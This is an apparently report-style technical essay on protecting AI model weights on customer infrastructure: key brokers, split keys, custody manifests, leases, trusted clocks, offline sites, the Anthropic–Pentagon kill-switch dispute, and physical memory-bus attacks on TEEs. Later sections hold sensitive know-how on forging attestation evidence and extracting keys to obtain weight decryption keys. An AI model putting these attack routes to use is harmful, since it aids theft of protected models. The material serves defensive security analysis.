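The more serious weakness of an on-site HSM is the broker that sends it commands. If the broker runs on an ordinary server, the customer's administrator can alter it to command the key's release without checking any evidence. The HSM would release the key because the command came from the usual program with the usual password. To prevent this, the vendor can run the broker in a TEE that the HSM checks, or use an HSM that enforces the release policy itself. NVIDIA recommends that the vendor control the model-key policy while the customer controls the infrastructure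 and its availability. This division is sensible if the vendor's control doesn't depend on a server that the customer can alter.

A third party can protect both sides by holding the decryption keys. It might agree to release them only under the vendor's policy, and to stop releasing them on the vendor's instruction only if the contract allows it. Both sides then have to trust its staff and security, and it becomes an attractive target for attackers if it holds keys for several vendors.

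Software companies have long sold programs that run only while a dongle, a small device holding a secret, is plugged into the computer. A dongle could hold the wrapping key and work without a network, but a simple one would unwrap the data key for any program that sent it a request, including one the customer had written. To protect the weights, the dongle would have to verify the CVM's evidence itself, which requires current reference values, up-to-date information on revoked certificates and a trustworthy clock. These are hard to provide without a network connection. The customer also has unlimited time to take the dongle apart. A dongle makes more sense as an additional requirement, for example to show that an authorised employee is present when the model starts.

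Splitting the key means that no single organisation can release it. Adi Shamir published a method in 1979 that works for any number of holders. To make three shares of which any two are enough, the vendor picks a secret random number a and a prime p larger than any possible key, and defines:

f(x) = DK + a·x (mod p)

It gives f(1) to one holder, f(2) to another and f(3) to the last. Two points determine a straight line, so any two holders can recover the key. The holders of f(1) and f(2), for instance, calculate:

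2·f(1) − f(2) = DK (mod p)

One share fits every possible key equally well, so its holder learns nothing about DK.

Each holder can check the CVM's evidence independently and encrypt its share with K. The CVM then combines the shares in protected memory. An attacker who has broken into one holder's broker still can't get the key. The holders shouldn't combine their shares on an ordinary server, because its administrator could copy the resulting key.

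If the vendor, the customer and a third party each hold one share of the key, and any two shares are enough to release it, the customer is protected because the vendor can't switch the model off alone. But the customer and the third party can also release the key to an altered machine without the vendor's consent. A vendor mainly worried about secrecy would give the customer no share or require all the shares, and the customer would have to accept that any one holder's refusal or outage could stop the model.

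### The Weight Custody Manifest

OPAQUE's standard, the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), puts the release policy into a document that accompanies the model. Imran Siddique explains the design in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The manifest identifies the weights, lists the approved measurements of the software that will run them, and specifies the hardware evidence the server must provide. The policy is signed by both the model's builder and a custodian, which runs the key-release service.

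The key release follows the same pattern as NVIDIA's. An optional link to OpenSSF Model Signing ties the manifest to the publisher's signature on the weights.

Signatures alone don't make a manifest trustworthy. A customer could write its own manifest, list altered software as approved, and sign it with two newly generated keys, and the signatures would all be valid. The broker therefore has to record in advance which manifest it accepts for each model, and ignore any other that arrives with a request. Siddique calls this pinning.

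The joint signature makes it harder for either party to change the agreed terms secretly and gives an auditor a specific document to inspect, but it can't ensure that the broker follows those terms. If the customer is also the custodian, its administrator could alter the broker to skip the manifest, so a vendor that distrusts the customer needs a different custodian or a broker protected by a TEE.

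WCM is at an early stage, and its specification hasn't reached version 1.0. In Siddique's demonstration, version 0.28.2 of the accompanying software released a placeholder key for an approved measurement and refused to release one for a measurement that wasn't on the list. The evidence was synthetic, and the program loaded no weights. All 91 of the project's published tests passed, but he describes them as a self-test rather than independent certification. They use invented certificate authorities and don't cover the cryptographic checks on GPUs.

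According to Help Net Security, OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on real hardware, using an NVIDIA H100 and separate AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. These tests are more relevant, but OPAQUE is the only source for them, and a cloud server doesn't reproduce the conditions in a customer's building.

Siddique points out that somebody still has to review the approved software for functions that export the weights before the manifest is signed. WCM also requires the server to renew its permission and to wipe the key if it doesn't, but Siddique concedes that the Python code can't by itself ensure that the key is gone from memory. For now, WCM is more useful as a template for an agreement than as something a vendor could rely on to protect a valuable model.

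### Why the broker is the best target

An attacker who targets a protected server has to defeat its hardware or find a flaw in its software, and gets one copy of one model. The broker may hold the keys to every copy, so someone who controls it can obtain all 200 keys in the case of the vendor with 40 customers and five versions. Getting the encrypted files is no obstacle, since vendors ship them assuming that strangers may obtain them.

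An attacker could obtain a key without stealing it directly, by tampering with any part of the "verifier policies". The Confidential Computing Consortium uses this term as shorthand for the endorsements of the hardware, the reference values and the rules for judging evidence. An extra reference value would let altered software pass verification, and a false root certificate would let a server that only imitates a TEE pass. In both cases the broker would work correctly and record the release as an ordinary one.

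An attacker could also target the system that builds the vendor's software. If malicious code gets into an image before the vendor signs it and registers its measurement, the image will pass every later check. The Confidential Computing Consortium therefore recommends checking the build environment for tampering before each build.

NVIDIA excludes a corrupt administrator of the key service from its threat model, so the vendor has to deal with that risk itself. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 security controls to protect weights against organised criminals and insiders. The controls are designed to be introduced within six to 12 months.

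Dual approval is one of the cheaper defences. The vendor configures the broker to accept a new policy, reference value or root certificate only with signatures from two people, each using a separate hardware token. One bribed employee or stolen password is then not enough to make a change. The same rule has to cover updates to the broker's software, because an administrator who can replace the software can remove the signature check. Dual approval also fails if the second person signs whatever the first one sends, so the second person should rebuild the image and compare its digest before signing.

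Audit logs help the vendor find out what has gone wrong. NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* requires a record of each release, refusal or failed connection, with the key identifier, request identifier and policy version. If the vendor discovers that a policy version contained a bad reference value, it can search for every key released under that version. It can also look for odd patterns, such as five key requests in one night from a server that normally restarts once a month.

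The logs have to go to a separate system that the broker's administrators can't edit, so that an intruder can't delete the evidence. The customer can also use the logs to check whether a refusal came from its own server, an expired certificate or a change by the vendor. NVIDIA specifies that logs must not contain prompts, answers, keys or model data, so the vendor can share them without exposing either side's secrets. But the logs only cover requests to the broker, so they won't show if someone extracts the data key from a running CVM and decrypts a copy of the weights elsewhere.

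## Expiry, revocation and operation without a network

Once the key broker has released the data key, the vendor can't take it back. The vendor can configure the broker to refuse the next request, but a server that is already running doesn't need to make one.

NVIDIA's acceptance tests for its reference architecture also check revocation only at startup. In one test in *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*, the vendor disables a model's key, and the operator checks that decryption fails "during boot or startup". A separate list for confidential virtual machines (CVMs) that run without Kubernetes includes the same test. Neither list tests whether a running model stops, so a customer could pass every test and still use the model for a year after the vendor disabled its key, if the server stayed up that long.

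### Making a running model ask again

A lease closes this gap. Along with the data key, the CVM receives a licence token, a short statement signed by the vendor. The token lists the model version, the customer, the registered processors and an expiry date. A licensing program in the CVM checks the signature with a public key built into the approved image, and requests a new token before the old one expires. If no new token arrives in time, the program stops the model.

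*Separating Intelligence from Inference* proposes a weaker kind of token, a device-bound licence. It contains the key to the weights, encrypted for one device's trusted execution environment (TEE), but the paper gives it no expiry date. The paper also says local models have the advantage of working during a vendor outage. But if a model never has to contact the vendor, the vendor cannot withdraw it.

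The licensing program has to run inside the CVM because the broker can only refuse requests, and the customer can block any shutdown message from the vendor. If the program ran on the host, the customer's administrator could remove it. Inside the CVM, it is part of the software that the broker checks before releasing the key, so an image without it would not receive the key. The program should also fail closed, so that the model stops if the program crashes.

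Deleting the data key doesn't stop a running model. The CVM needed the key only to load the weights, and the eight GPUs now hold a terabyte of decrypted weights. The simplest remedy is to shut down the whole CVM, because the GPUs wipe their memory when they reset. The licensing program could also set the GPUs' ready-state to 0. According to NVIDIA, doing this after attestation prevents the driver from loading until someone resets the entire CVM. After the reset, the CVM would have to request the key from the broker again.

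The broker can also repeat remote attestation at each renewal, using its current policy. If a chip maker revokes a certificate in May, a server that relies on it will fail its next renewal, even if the server started in March. Repeating attestation still does not detect an intruder who has altered only the memory of a running program.

### How long a lease should last

Let L be the length of the lease and r the time between renewals, each of which grants a full new lease. If the vendor revokes access just after a renewal, the customer can keep using the model for almost the whole of L. If the connection fails just before a renewal, the server has already used up r and has L − r left. So:

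longest use after revocation = L

outage that a running model always survives = L − r

| Lease (L) | Renewal (r) | Longest use after revocation | Outage always survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Every hour | 24 hours | 23 hours |
| 1 day | Every 12 hours | 24 hours | 12 hours |
| 30 days | Every day | 30 days | 29 days |
| 30 days | Every 7 days | 30 days | 23 days |

Frequent renewals help the customer and require only a few messages from the vendor, so the two sides have little reason to argue about r. They will argue about L, because every extra day of protection against outages also gives a revoked customer another day of use. If a customer blocks the vendor's messages, revocation takes effect after a delay of L. If the broker's refusal to renew cancels the current lease, an honest customer's server stops no later than the next renewal.

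If a customer can already read the weights, a one-day lease is hardly better than a thirty-day one, because the customer can copy them elsewhere within minutes. A short lease is more useful when the customer can't read them yet. If somebody publishes an attack on the customer's processors, the customer has only until the lease ends to learn it and extract the weights. A short lease also limits the damage if the customer is using the model in a way the vendor objects to. Thirty days with daily renewal seems reasonable for an ordinary commercial model. For a model with dangerous capabilities, a vendor has good reason to insist on a day or less.

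All these figures assume that the server stays on. If it restarts during a network outage, the CVM loses the key and can't get it back from the broker until the connection returns, even if the lease hasn't expired. The operator can postpone maintenance until then, but a power cut would still erase the key. To allow restarts without a connection, the vendor has to let the server store the key and the lease on its disk, sealed to that machine. Enforcing the lease then depends on a clock and a disk that the customer controls.

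### Stopped clocks and restored disks

A CVM usually gets the date from its host or from a time server on the network. A customer whose lease ends on 31 March could make both report 15 March indefinitely.

*TriHaRd* (2025) describes a time service shared by several machines and considers an attacker who controls the operating system and possibly the hypervisor. The attacker tries to speed up or slow down a protected program's clock, or make it jump forwards or backwards, without stopping the time service, so that the program keeps running.

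T3E, an earlier system, reads the time from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) in the same machine. *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (2025) explains two of its weaknesses. The first is that an attacker can delay the TPM's messages. T3E responds by limiting how often a program can use the same timestamp, and halts the program when it reaches the limit. A low limit stalls honest programs, while a high one leaves room for delays, and the right number varies with the program and the hardware. The second weakness is that a TPM's owner can configure its clock to run up to 32.5% fast or slow. At the slow extreme, leases would last:

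24 hours ÷ 0.675 ≈ 35.6 hours

30 days ÷ 0.675 ≈ 44.4 days

That is a modest gain for the customer, and a vendor could allow for it by shortening the lease.

The same paper found more serious flaws in Triad, in which a group of TEEs keep time together and consult an outside time server when they lose track of it. An attacker could falsify the time on one machine and spread the error to the others. Sharing timekeeping among machines also helps less in an on-site deployment, because the customer may control every host in the group. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trustworthy clocks, adds that existing trusted-time systems for TEEs lack a secure way to synchronise with external time.

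Some processors can give a CVM a cycle counter that the hypervisor can't adjust. The CVM can use this counter to time a lease accurately while it keeps running, but the counter doesn't show the date or how long the server was switched off.

The customer can also attack the CVM's stored records. Suppose the CVM saves the latest date it has seen to its encrypted disk and won't start if the clock shows an earlier date. The customer copies the disk on 15 March, then restores the copy in April and sets the clock back to 15 March. The old record still decrypts because the CVM wrote it, and the expired lease works again.

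A monotonic counter, which can only go up, exposes an old copy of the CVM's record. Each time the CVM saves the record, it includes a number and raises the counter, which is kept in the TPM, to the same number. If the counter is at 42 and the record contains 41, the record is out of date.

The CVM should save record 42, raise the counter to 42, and only then answer prompts, because the power can fail between these steps. If it fails after the CVM saves the record but before it raises the counter, the CVM finds a record one ahead of the counter when it restarts, raises the counter and continues. If the CVM raised the counter first and lost power before saving the record, an honest customer would have a record that looks old, and the model wouldn't start.

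Even a perfect counter can't enforce an expiry date if the customer stops the clock. The vendor can avoid this by leasing running time rather than calendar time. A thirty-day lease becomes 720 hours, which the CVM measures with its cycle counter, deducting each hour before it begins. Updating the TPM's counter once an hour comes to 8,760 updates a year, too few to slow the model noticeably. A customer that switches the server off at night can spread the hours over more than thirty days, but can't get more of them. The vendor could also lease a fixed number of tokens, which requires no clock.

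These schemes still depend on a counter inside the customer's machine. Someone who can break into the TPM may be able to reset the counter. If a virtual TPM keeps its state on the customer's disk, the customer can restore an earlier copy of that state along with everything else. When a server has a network connection, the vendor can keep the count at the broker, where the customer can't reach it.

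### Sites with no connection

Some military and intelligence sites are air-gapped, and Google already sells a version of its Gemini models that runs without an internet connection. At an air-gapped site, everything the attestation verifier normally downloads has to be available locally. NVIDIA tells operators to store the GPUs' reference measurements in advance, because the verifier needs them whenever it checks a GPU. The verifier also needs the chip makers' certificates and revocation lists.

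The site needs a local broker too, with its keys in an on-site hardware security module. The broker can generate its own nonces, so it can tell whether evidence is recent without outside help. But the cached certificates and lists expire, and NVIDIA's tests require attestation to fail when they do, so if the site misses an update, its model may not restart. If the vendor relaxes the rule, the site will keep accepting chips that their maker has since revoked.

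A courier can replace the network for lease renewals. The CVM writes a nonce and its evidence to a drive, and the customer's staff take the drive to the vendor. The vendor checks the evidence and signs a lease that contains the nonce, so the customer can't reuse an older lease. Suppose the courier comes every 30 days and each lease lasts 45. The formulas then give:

longest use after revocation = 45 days

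delay in renewal that the site always survives = 45 − 30 = 15 days

The CVM has to stay on while the drive is away, or store the nonce safely, because it will reject the lease if it restarts with a new nonce.

Many secure sites won't let a drive leave once somebody has connected it to an internal machine. The vendor can still send leases in, but it no longer receives evidence from the server, so it has to rely on the local broker's checks and the customer's word.

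Model updates also have to arrive by hand. For sites with a slow one-way link, *Separating Intelligence from Inference* suggests sending only the weights that have changed, and estimates that this would cut the size of minor updates by 95–98%. For the 1 TB example model, that would leave 20 to 50 GB. This would add work at the site, because the CVM would have to apply the changes in protected memory and then encrypt the new version before storing it.

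Hardware failures are harder to plan for. A replacement GPU has a different identifier, so the broker rejects the server until the vendor adds the new chip to its list. A key sealed to a failed motherboard may be lost. The vendor can register a spare server in advance, but this gives the customer a second approved machine on which to run the model or practise attacks. If a failed machine goes out for repair with a stored key and an unexpired lease, the vendor has to trust the customer to wipe the machine.

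| Arrangement | What the vendor loses |
|---|---|
| Cached certificates and revocation lists | The ability to reject newly revoked chips before the next delivery |
| Local broker | Immediate records of key requests, and the power to refuse a particular restart |
| Leases delivered by hand | Revocation in less than L, and the server's evidence if drives can't leave |
| Spare server registered in advance | Assurance that only one machine is running the model |
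| Permanent licence | Any technical means of ending access or forcing an update |

None of these losses lets the customer read the weights directly. The CVM and GPUs protect the weights as they would on a connected server, but if that protection fails, the vendor may take weeks to respond.

### What the customer risks

With a lease, a fault at another company can stop the customer's model. To pass NVIDIA's tests, a workload must fail closed when the key service is unavailable and give the operator an error that helps locate the fault. Failing closed is the right rule for protecting the weights, but a hospital that uses the model to sort urgent cases may prefer a system that keeps working. The customer can ask for two brokers in different places and keep a second server running with the model already loaded. It can also negotiate a grace period after the lease expires, which has the same effect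 as a longer lease.

A vendor can also use the lease to stop a model deliberately, even if the customer has been honest. It might threaten not to renew during a price dispute, or a government might order it to cut off customers in another country.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 this fear became part of a legal dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War. The department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its contractual bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and the department declared the company a supply chain risk.

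The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out both sides' claims. In a March memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" the model or alter its behaviour during military operations. Anthropic replied that it only supplied the model and couldn't "access, alter, or shut down" a copy once the department had deployed it. It added that it couldn't see the department's prompts and that its limits on use existed only in the contract. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported in April that the company also told a federal appeals court it had no "kill switch".

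Anthropic had the better evidence on whether it could access or disable deployed models. The California court found that the government hadn't rebutted Anthropic's account and had backed away from the claim about access. The official record contained no explanation of how Anthropic could disable a deployed model. In August the court set aside the department's designation.

A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a broader law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority answered the point about the kill switch by saying that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version. The majority wrote that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The dissenting judge thought the law covered deliberate subversion and deception,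 but not a company that openly enforced its restrictions.

The majority's point applies to any customer that needs updates, but testing weakens it. The California court noted that the department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it, and that nothing in the record explained why such tests would miss hidden biases. Tests can still miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances, so they don't fully rebut the majority's point.

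The appeal was still pending in November. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear it.

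The Pentagon depended on Claude even without an off-switch. WTOP News' *AI company Anthropic sues Trump administration* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had six months to phase out Claude, which was deeply embedded in its classified systems. The customer can also put pressure on the vendor. According to the California court, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide its services without the restrictions.

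A vendor that uses leases couldn't give Anthropic's answer. If Claude had needed a new lease every day, Anthropic could have stopped it within a day by refusing to renew. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military customer faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. His argument would be stronger against a supplier that could enforce its terms by letting a lease run out.

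### Limiting the vendor's power

A customer can negotiate a contract that lets the vendor refuse renewal only for listed reasons, such as non-payment or evidence of theft, and only after notice. But a lease can expire long before a court hears a complaint, so the customer may want signed leases that cover the notice period in advance. If the contract promises 90 days' notice, for example, the vendor could ensure that the customer always holds leases for the next 90 days. The vendor then couldn't cut the customer off any sooner, even after catching it stealing. As a compromise, an independent party could hold the later leases and release them unless an arbitrator finds that the customer has broken the agreed rules.

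Escrow protects the customer if the vendor goes bankrupt or abandons the model. An escrow agent holds what the customer needs to keep the model running and releases it under conditions set in the contract. The agent doesn't need readable weights, but the data key alone isn't enough, because somebody has to approve the measurements of later updates. The escrow agreement should also cover the authority to sign leases and reference values, and the source code of the CVM's software so that somebody can repair it.

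The customer may also want the right to keep using an old version while it tests the next one. The vendor will want an exception for versions with serious security flaws, and the customer should ask who decides which flaws are serious.

A customer that can't accept any remote control can choose open weights instead. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, values them because people can run and adapt them "without ongoing dependence on a centralized provider". If another company must never be able to stop a system, an older open model may be the better choice, or at least a sensible backup for a leased model.

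## Attacks by someone who can open the server

Attestation, key release and leases all depend on processors that keep secrets from whoever owns them, and the companies that make those processors don't promise that they will. NVIDIA excludes physical attack and side channels from the threat model of its on-site reference architecture. AMD makes the same exclusion for SEV-SNP in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and says it plans no mitigation. Intel says the memory encryption in its server processors offers "limited confidentiality protection, and no integrity or anti-replay protection" against an attacker with physical capabilities.

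These exclusions make some sense in a cloud, where the operator guards the building. But *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) points out that many people use trusted execution environments (TEEs) precisely because they don't want to trust the operator.

According to Unmitigated Risk's *Confidential Computing's Inconvenient Truth* (2026), Intel built SGX, its first TEE, for desktop uses such as playing protected films, where the attacker owns the machine. SGX protects part of one program, called an enclave, rather than a whole virtual machine. Intel later weakened the memory encryption to make the technology work on large servers. A vendor that sends such a server to a customer again faces an attacker who owns the machine, but the encryption is now weaker.

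### Why encrypted memory still leaks

Server processors from Intel and AMD mix the physical address into the encryption of each piece of data. If k is the memory key, a the address and x the data, the memory chips store:

c = E(k, a, x)

Sakurai explains that the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext while the key stays the same, which cryptographers call deterministic encryption. If a program stores a yes-or-no setting at one address, somebody watching the wires sees only two ciphertexts there. Once they learn which one means "yes", they can read the setting without knowing the key.

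Leaking a setting like that may not matter, but cryptographic software can leak a secret number in the same way. The software often processes the number a few bits at a time, looking up each group of bits in a small table. An observer who recognises the encrypted table entries can work out which ones the program used and recover the number. Chuang and colleagues extracted an Intel key by observing a single signing operation.

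The formula has no version number either, so the processor can't determine whether c is the latest value for that address or an older one. An attacker who can write to the memory chips can put an old value back, and it will decrypt normally. Protection against this is called freshness. Integrity protection, which detects altered data, isn't enough, because the old value was once genuine.

The usual remedy is to include a counter in the encryption and change it with every write. The same data then encrypts differently each time, and an old value no longer matches the current counter. But the processor can't hold billions of counters on the chip, so it has to store them in ordinary memory and protect them with more counters, in a tree like the one dm-verity builds for a disk.

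Suppose a processor handles memory in lines of 64 bytes and gives each line an 8-byte counter and an 8-byte authentication code. The extra data takes up at least 16 ÷ 64, or 25%, of the size of the protected memory. If each line of the tree holds eight counters, the tree grows like this:

| Protected memory | Lines to protect | Levels in the tree | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 MiB | 2<sup>23</sup> | 8 | at least 128 MiB |
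| 1 TiB | 2<sup>34</sup> | 12 | at least 256 GiB |

The processor may have to check several levels before it can trust what it reads, and must update them whenever it writes. dm-verity avoids these updates because the weights on the disk never change. Chuang and colleagues say that Intel moved to deterministic encryption to raise the limit on encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. Intel has discontinued the earlier design, partly for performance reasons, according to Sakurai.

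### Four attacks on server memory

In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues showed in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* that they could see which memory addresses a protected program used on an SGX machine, because the processor doesn't encrypt addresses. Their equipment cost about $170,000, but the attacks published from 2024 onwards need equipment that a hobbyist can afford.

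BadRAM (2024) exploited a small chip on each memory module that stores the module's size, which the processor reads at start-up. According to *When Memory Lies*, a false entry in that chip can give one memory location two addresses, only one of which the processor protects. The researchers used this to corrupt or replay encrypted data on AMD processors. *BadRAM* (De Meulemeester and Wilke, 2025) puts the cost at about $10 and says that the attacker needs access to the module only once. The attack broke SEV-SNP's attestation end to end. AMD responded with a start-up check for duplicate addresses, which Intel's server TEEs also have.

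Battering RAM (2025), an attack by some of the same researchers, got past that check using an interposer, a circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) notes that the interposer evades checks made only at start-up. Intel says the attack let the researchers read and write anything in memory that SGX protects. KU Leuven, the Belgian university that led the work, says the board costs less than 50 euros. SecurityWeek reported that the attack also works against AMD's SEV-SNP.

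WireTap (2025), by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, used a passive interposer, which reads signals without altering them. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reported that the researchers built it from second-hand electronics for less than $1,000 and extracted the key used to sign SGX's attestation evidence.

Battering RAM and WireTap both used DDR4, an older type of memory. A server with Intel TDX and eight B200 GPUs uses DDR5, so TEE.fail (2025), which attacks DDR5, matters more to the example vendor. Chuang and colleagues built a listening device for DDR5 with tweezers, simple soldering irons and outdated measuring equipment. They also changed the operating system's kernel so that the data they wanted passed through the one memory channel they could observe. The customer's administrator could make that change, but a technician with only a key to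 the server room couldn't.

On Intel processors, TEE.fail recovered the key that Intel's software uses to certify attestation keys. The machine was fully updated, and Intel's checks rated it fully trusted. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, TEE.fail took signing keys from OpenSSL, a common encryption library, while it ran inside a confidential virtual machine (CVM). AMD had added a feature that hides a CVM's encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but the feature doesn't hide it from someone reading the memory wires. Unmitigated Risk says TEE.fail also extracted AMD's attestation keys, but TEE.fail reports extracting only the OpenSSL keys on AMD.

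| Attack | Processors and memory | Physical access | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained | Manufacturer's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | AMD SEV-SNP; DDR4 and DDR5 modules | Once, to a memory module | About $10 | Ability to replay encrypted data and defeat attestation | AMD added a start-up check |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP; DDR4 | To the motherboard, to fit an interposer | Under €50 | On Intel, reading and writing of protected memory | Intel: out of scope, but an integrity mode on newer chips can help |
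| WireTap | Intel SGX on 3rd-generation Xeon; DDR4 | To fit a listening interposer | Under $1,000 | SGX attestation key | Intel: out of scope |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX on 5th-generation Xeon, AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5; DDR5 | To fit a listening interposer, plus control of the host's software | Under $1,000 | On Intel, the key that certifies attestation keys; on AMD, signing keys inside a CVM | Both: out of scope; AMD plans no mitigation |

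*TEE.fail* (2025) lists Intel's 4th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected too, so a vendor can't avoid the problem by choosing one of these newer models. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it can't fix the encryption in existing processors with an update.

### Attacks in 2026 that needed no interposer

Two attacks from 2026 recovered secrets built into chips at the factory. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* extracted the seed from which an AMD EPYC Milan processor derives its attestation keys, using software alone. The attackers first ran their own code on the security processor inside the chip, then exploited weak access controls on the component that holds the seed. Every firmware version's key comes from the same seed, so an attacker who has it can also calculate the keys for later versions, and a vendor can't restore trust in that chip by requiring an update.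 Milan is an older generation, and a vendor can refuse to support it.

Unmitigated Risk reports that in March a researcher named Ermolov extracted a root SGX key from Gemini Lake, a low-power Intel processor. Intel can't replace the key because it is fused into the hardware. Nobody would run a trillion-parameter model on Gemini Lake, but the result shows that a key built into a chip can eventually be extracted.

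A third attack applied BadRAM's central idea to ordinary PCs. *A Script, a RAM Chip, and Windows 11’s Toughest Defenses Fall* (2026) describes how researchers from Birmingham and Durham used a script to make some memory modules misreport themselves. This was enough to turn off security features in Windows 11, and the researchers didn't have to open the computer. If server modules have the same flaw, an intruder could attempt BadRAM remotely, though the start-up checks that AMD and Intel now use should catch it.

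### Stealing secrets from one server

An interposer on the example server would be a poor tool for copying a terabyte of weights. The weights are encrypted when they pass through the CPU's memory on their way to the GPUs, and the probe in TEE.fail covered only one of about 16 memory channels. The 32-byte data key is a much easier target.

A customer that recovered the CVM's temporary private key from memory could decrypt a recording of the broker's message to get the data key, and then decrypt the weights on any computer. None of these researchers attacked a model vendor's broker, but Chuang and colleagues carried out a similar attack on Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its transactions confidential. All the machines that run Secret Network share one master key, which each machine receives inside an SGX enclave. The researchers took one enclave's private key from memory and used it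 to obtain the master key.

Secret Network made this worse by giving every machine the same key. A model vendor that wraps one data key for all its customers takes the same risk.

### Passing off an ordinary computer as a protected one

An attacker who extracts an attestation key doesn't need to attack the server that runs the model at all. Suppose the vendor's broker accepts any genuine Intel processor. The customer leaves the vendor's server untouched, buys a used one, and extracts the key that certifies its attestation keys. It can then write a program for an ordinary computer that describes itself as an approved CVM and signs the description. The broker's checks turn out as follows:

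| The broker's check | Result for the forged evidence |
|---|---|
| Intel's certificate and revocation status | Valid, because the stolen key is genuine |
| Firmware version | Up to date |
| Nonce and public key | Match, because the program signs them itself |
| Measurements | Match, because the program copies the approved values |
| Eight GPU reports | Pass, if the customer can borrow them from genuine GPUs |
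| Processor's identifier | Not on the vendor's list, if the vendor has one |

Without a list of approved processors, the broker encrypts the data key for the program. The program has the private key in ordinary memory, so it can recover the data key and decrypt all 14,902 chunks of the file within minutes. In the broker's log, this looks like a normal release to a normal server. The key stolen from the processor also works against every other vendor that accepts any genuine processor, so somebody could sell forged evidence to people who have never opened a server.

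A list of registered processors stops this attack. Sakurai points out that a stolen attestation key remains tied to its chip, because Intel's certificate includes the chip's identifier. The program can misreport its software but can't present another processor's identifier. The attacker would have to extract the key from a registered server. If the vendor keeps a separate list for each customer, that key would release only that customer's copies.

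Registration doesn't make the registered server, which is in the customer's building, any harder to open. If the customer extracts the server's key, evidence forged with that key will have the right identifier and pass every check in the table. Registration does make the problem much smaller, because the vendor has to protect one known machine against tampering instead of worrying about every Xeon on the second-hand market.

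A dishonest customer might also extract the key before the vendor registers the server. Sakurai suggests resetting the attestation data when an organisation installs a machine, using Intel's SGX Factory Reset. It would be simpler for the vendor to buy the server from the manufacturer and deliver it sealed.

### What TEE.fail showed about NVIDIA's GPUs

In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine attestation report from an NVIDIA GPU in another computer as their own, alongside forged evidence from an Intel processor. They did not extract a key from an NVIDIA GPU or read a GPU's memory. They tested the attack on two applications built with dstack, the company Phala's tools for running software in TDX. One hosted programming notebooks and the other was a front end for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE protection.

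The GPU itself was not compromised. The vendor relies on measured software in the CVM to check that a GPU report comes from the GPU connected to that CVM. Once an attacker can forge the CPU's evidence, the vendor can't trust that measurement, and nothing ties the GPU report to the machine requesting the key.

A list of approved GPUs wouldn't have prevented this on a customer's site, because the customer can collect reports from the eight registered GPUs in the vendor's server. The list has to include the CPU as well. For the same reason, better GPU security can't make up for a stolen CPU attestation key.

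### The Blu-ray precedent

Film companies relied on SGX to protect Ultra HD Blu-ray films from the owners of the PCs that played them. The player software used it to guard decryption keys. SGX.Fail, a 2022 study, examined PowerDVD, one of the licensed players, and concluded that its maker couldn't meet its original security goals, probably because SGX updates took so long to reach users. Unmitigated Risk notes that vulnerable machines were still trusted for months after researchers disclosed the flaws.

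A company in that position can refuse to serve paying customers whose PCs lack an update, or it can accept machines it knows are vulnerable. A model vendor has fewer customers and can put an update deadline in each contract. But a deadline helps only if an update exists, and Intel has none for TEE.fail.

Intel dropped SGX from its consumer processors in 2021, so the film companies' customers couldn't run a player that required it on newer PCs. A customer that builds its business around a protected model has reason to ask what would happen if the chip maker changed or withdrew the protection.

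### Making the server harder to open

Makers of hardware security modules (HSMs) have long sold devices that react when someone opens them. IBM's 4758, sold from the late 1990s, had its own processor and battery-backed memory inside a protective enclosure. According to Unmitigated Risk, it erased its keys if someone opened the case, drilled through it or exposed it to extreme temperatures. It met Level 4, the highest level of FIPS 140-1, the US standard at the time. It could also run the buyer's own programs, so the idea of a sealed computer is well established.

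A server with eight GPUs is much harder to enclose. It gives off more than 10 kilowatts of heat, so air or coolant has to pass through the enclosure, and a probe could enter through any opening. Technicians also have to replace GPUs and power supplies that fail. A false tamper alarm would stop the customer's model. A later section describes the tamper response in Google's on-site Gemini appliance.

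Cutting the power when someone opens the server's enclosure clears the weights from the GPUs and the keys from memory, but the secrets built into the processors survive. An attacker could therefore fit an interposer while the server is off, restart it, and request the data key. One solution would be to put a small HSM inside the case, connected to the sensors, holding a secret that the broker requires for each release. If the HSM erased that secret when someone opened the case, the server could not get another data key until the vendor had inspected it. This is a design suggestion that a vendor would need to test on real hardware before relying on it.

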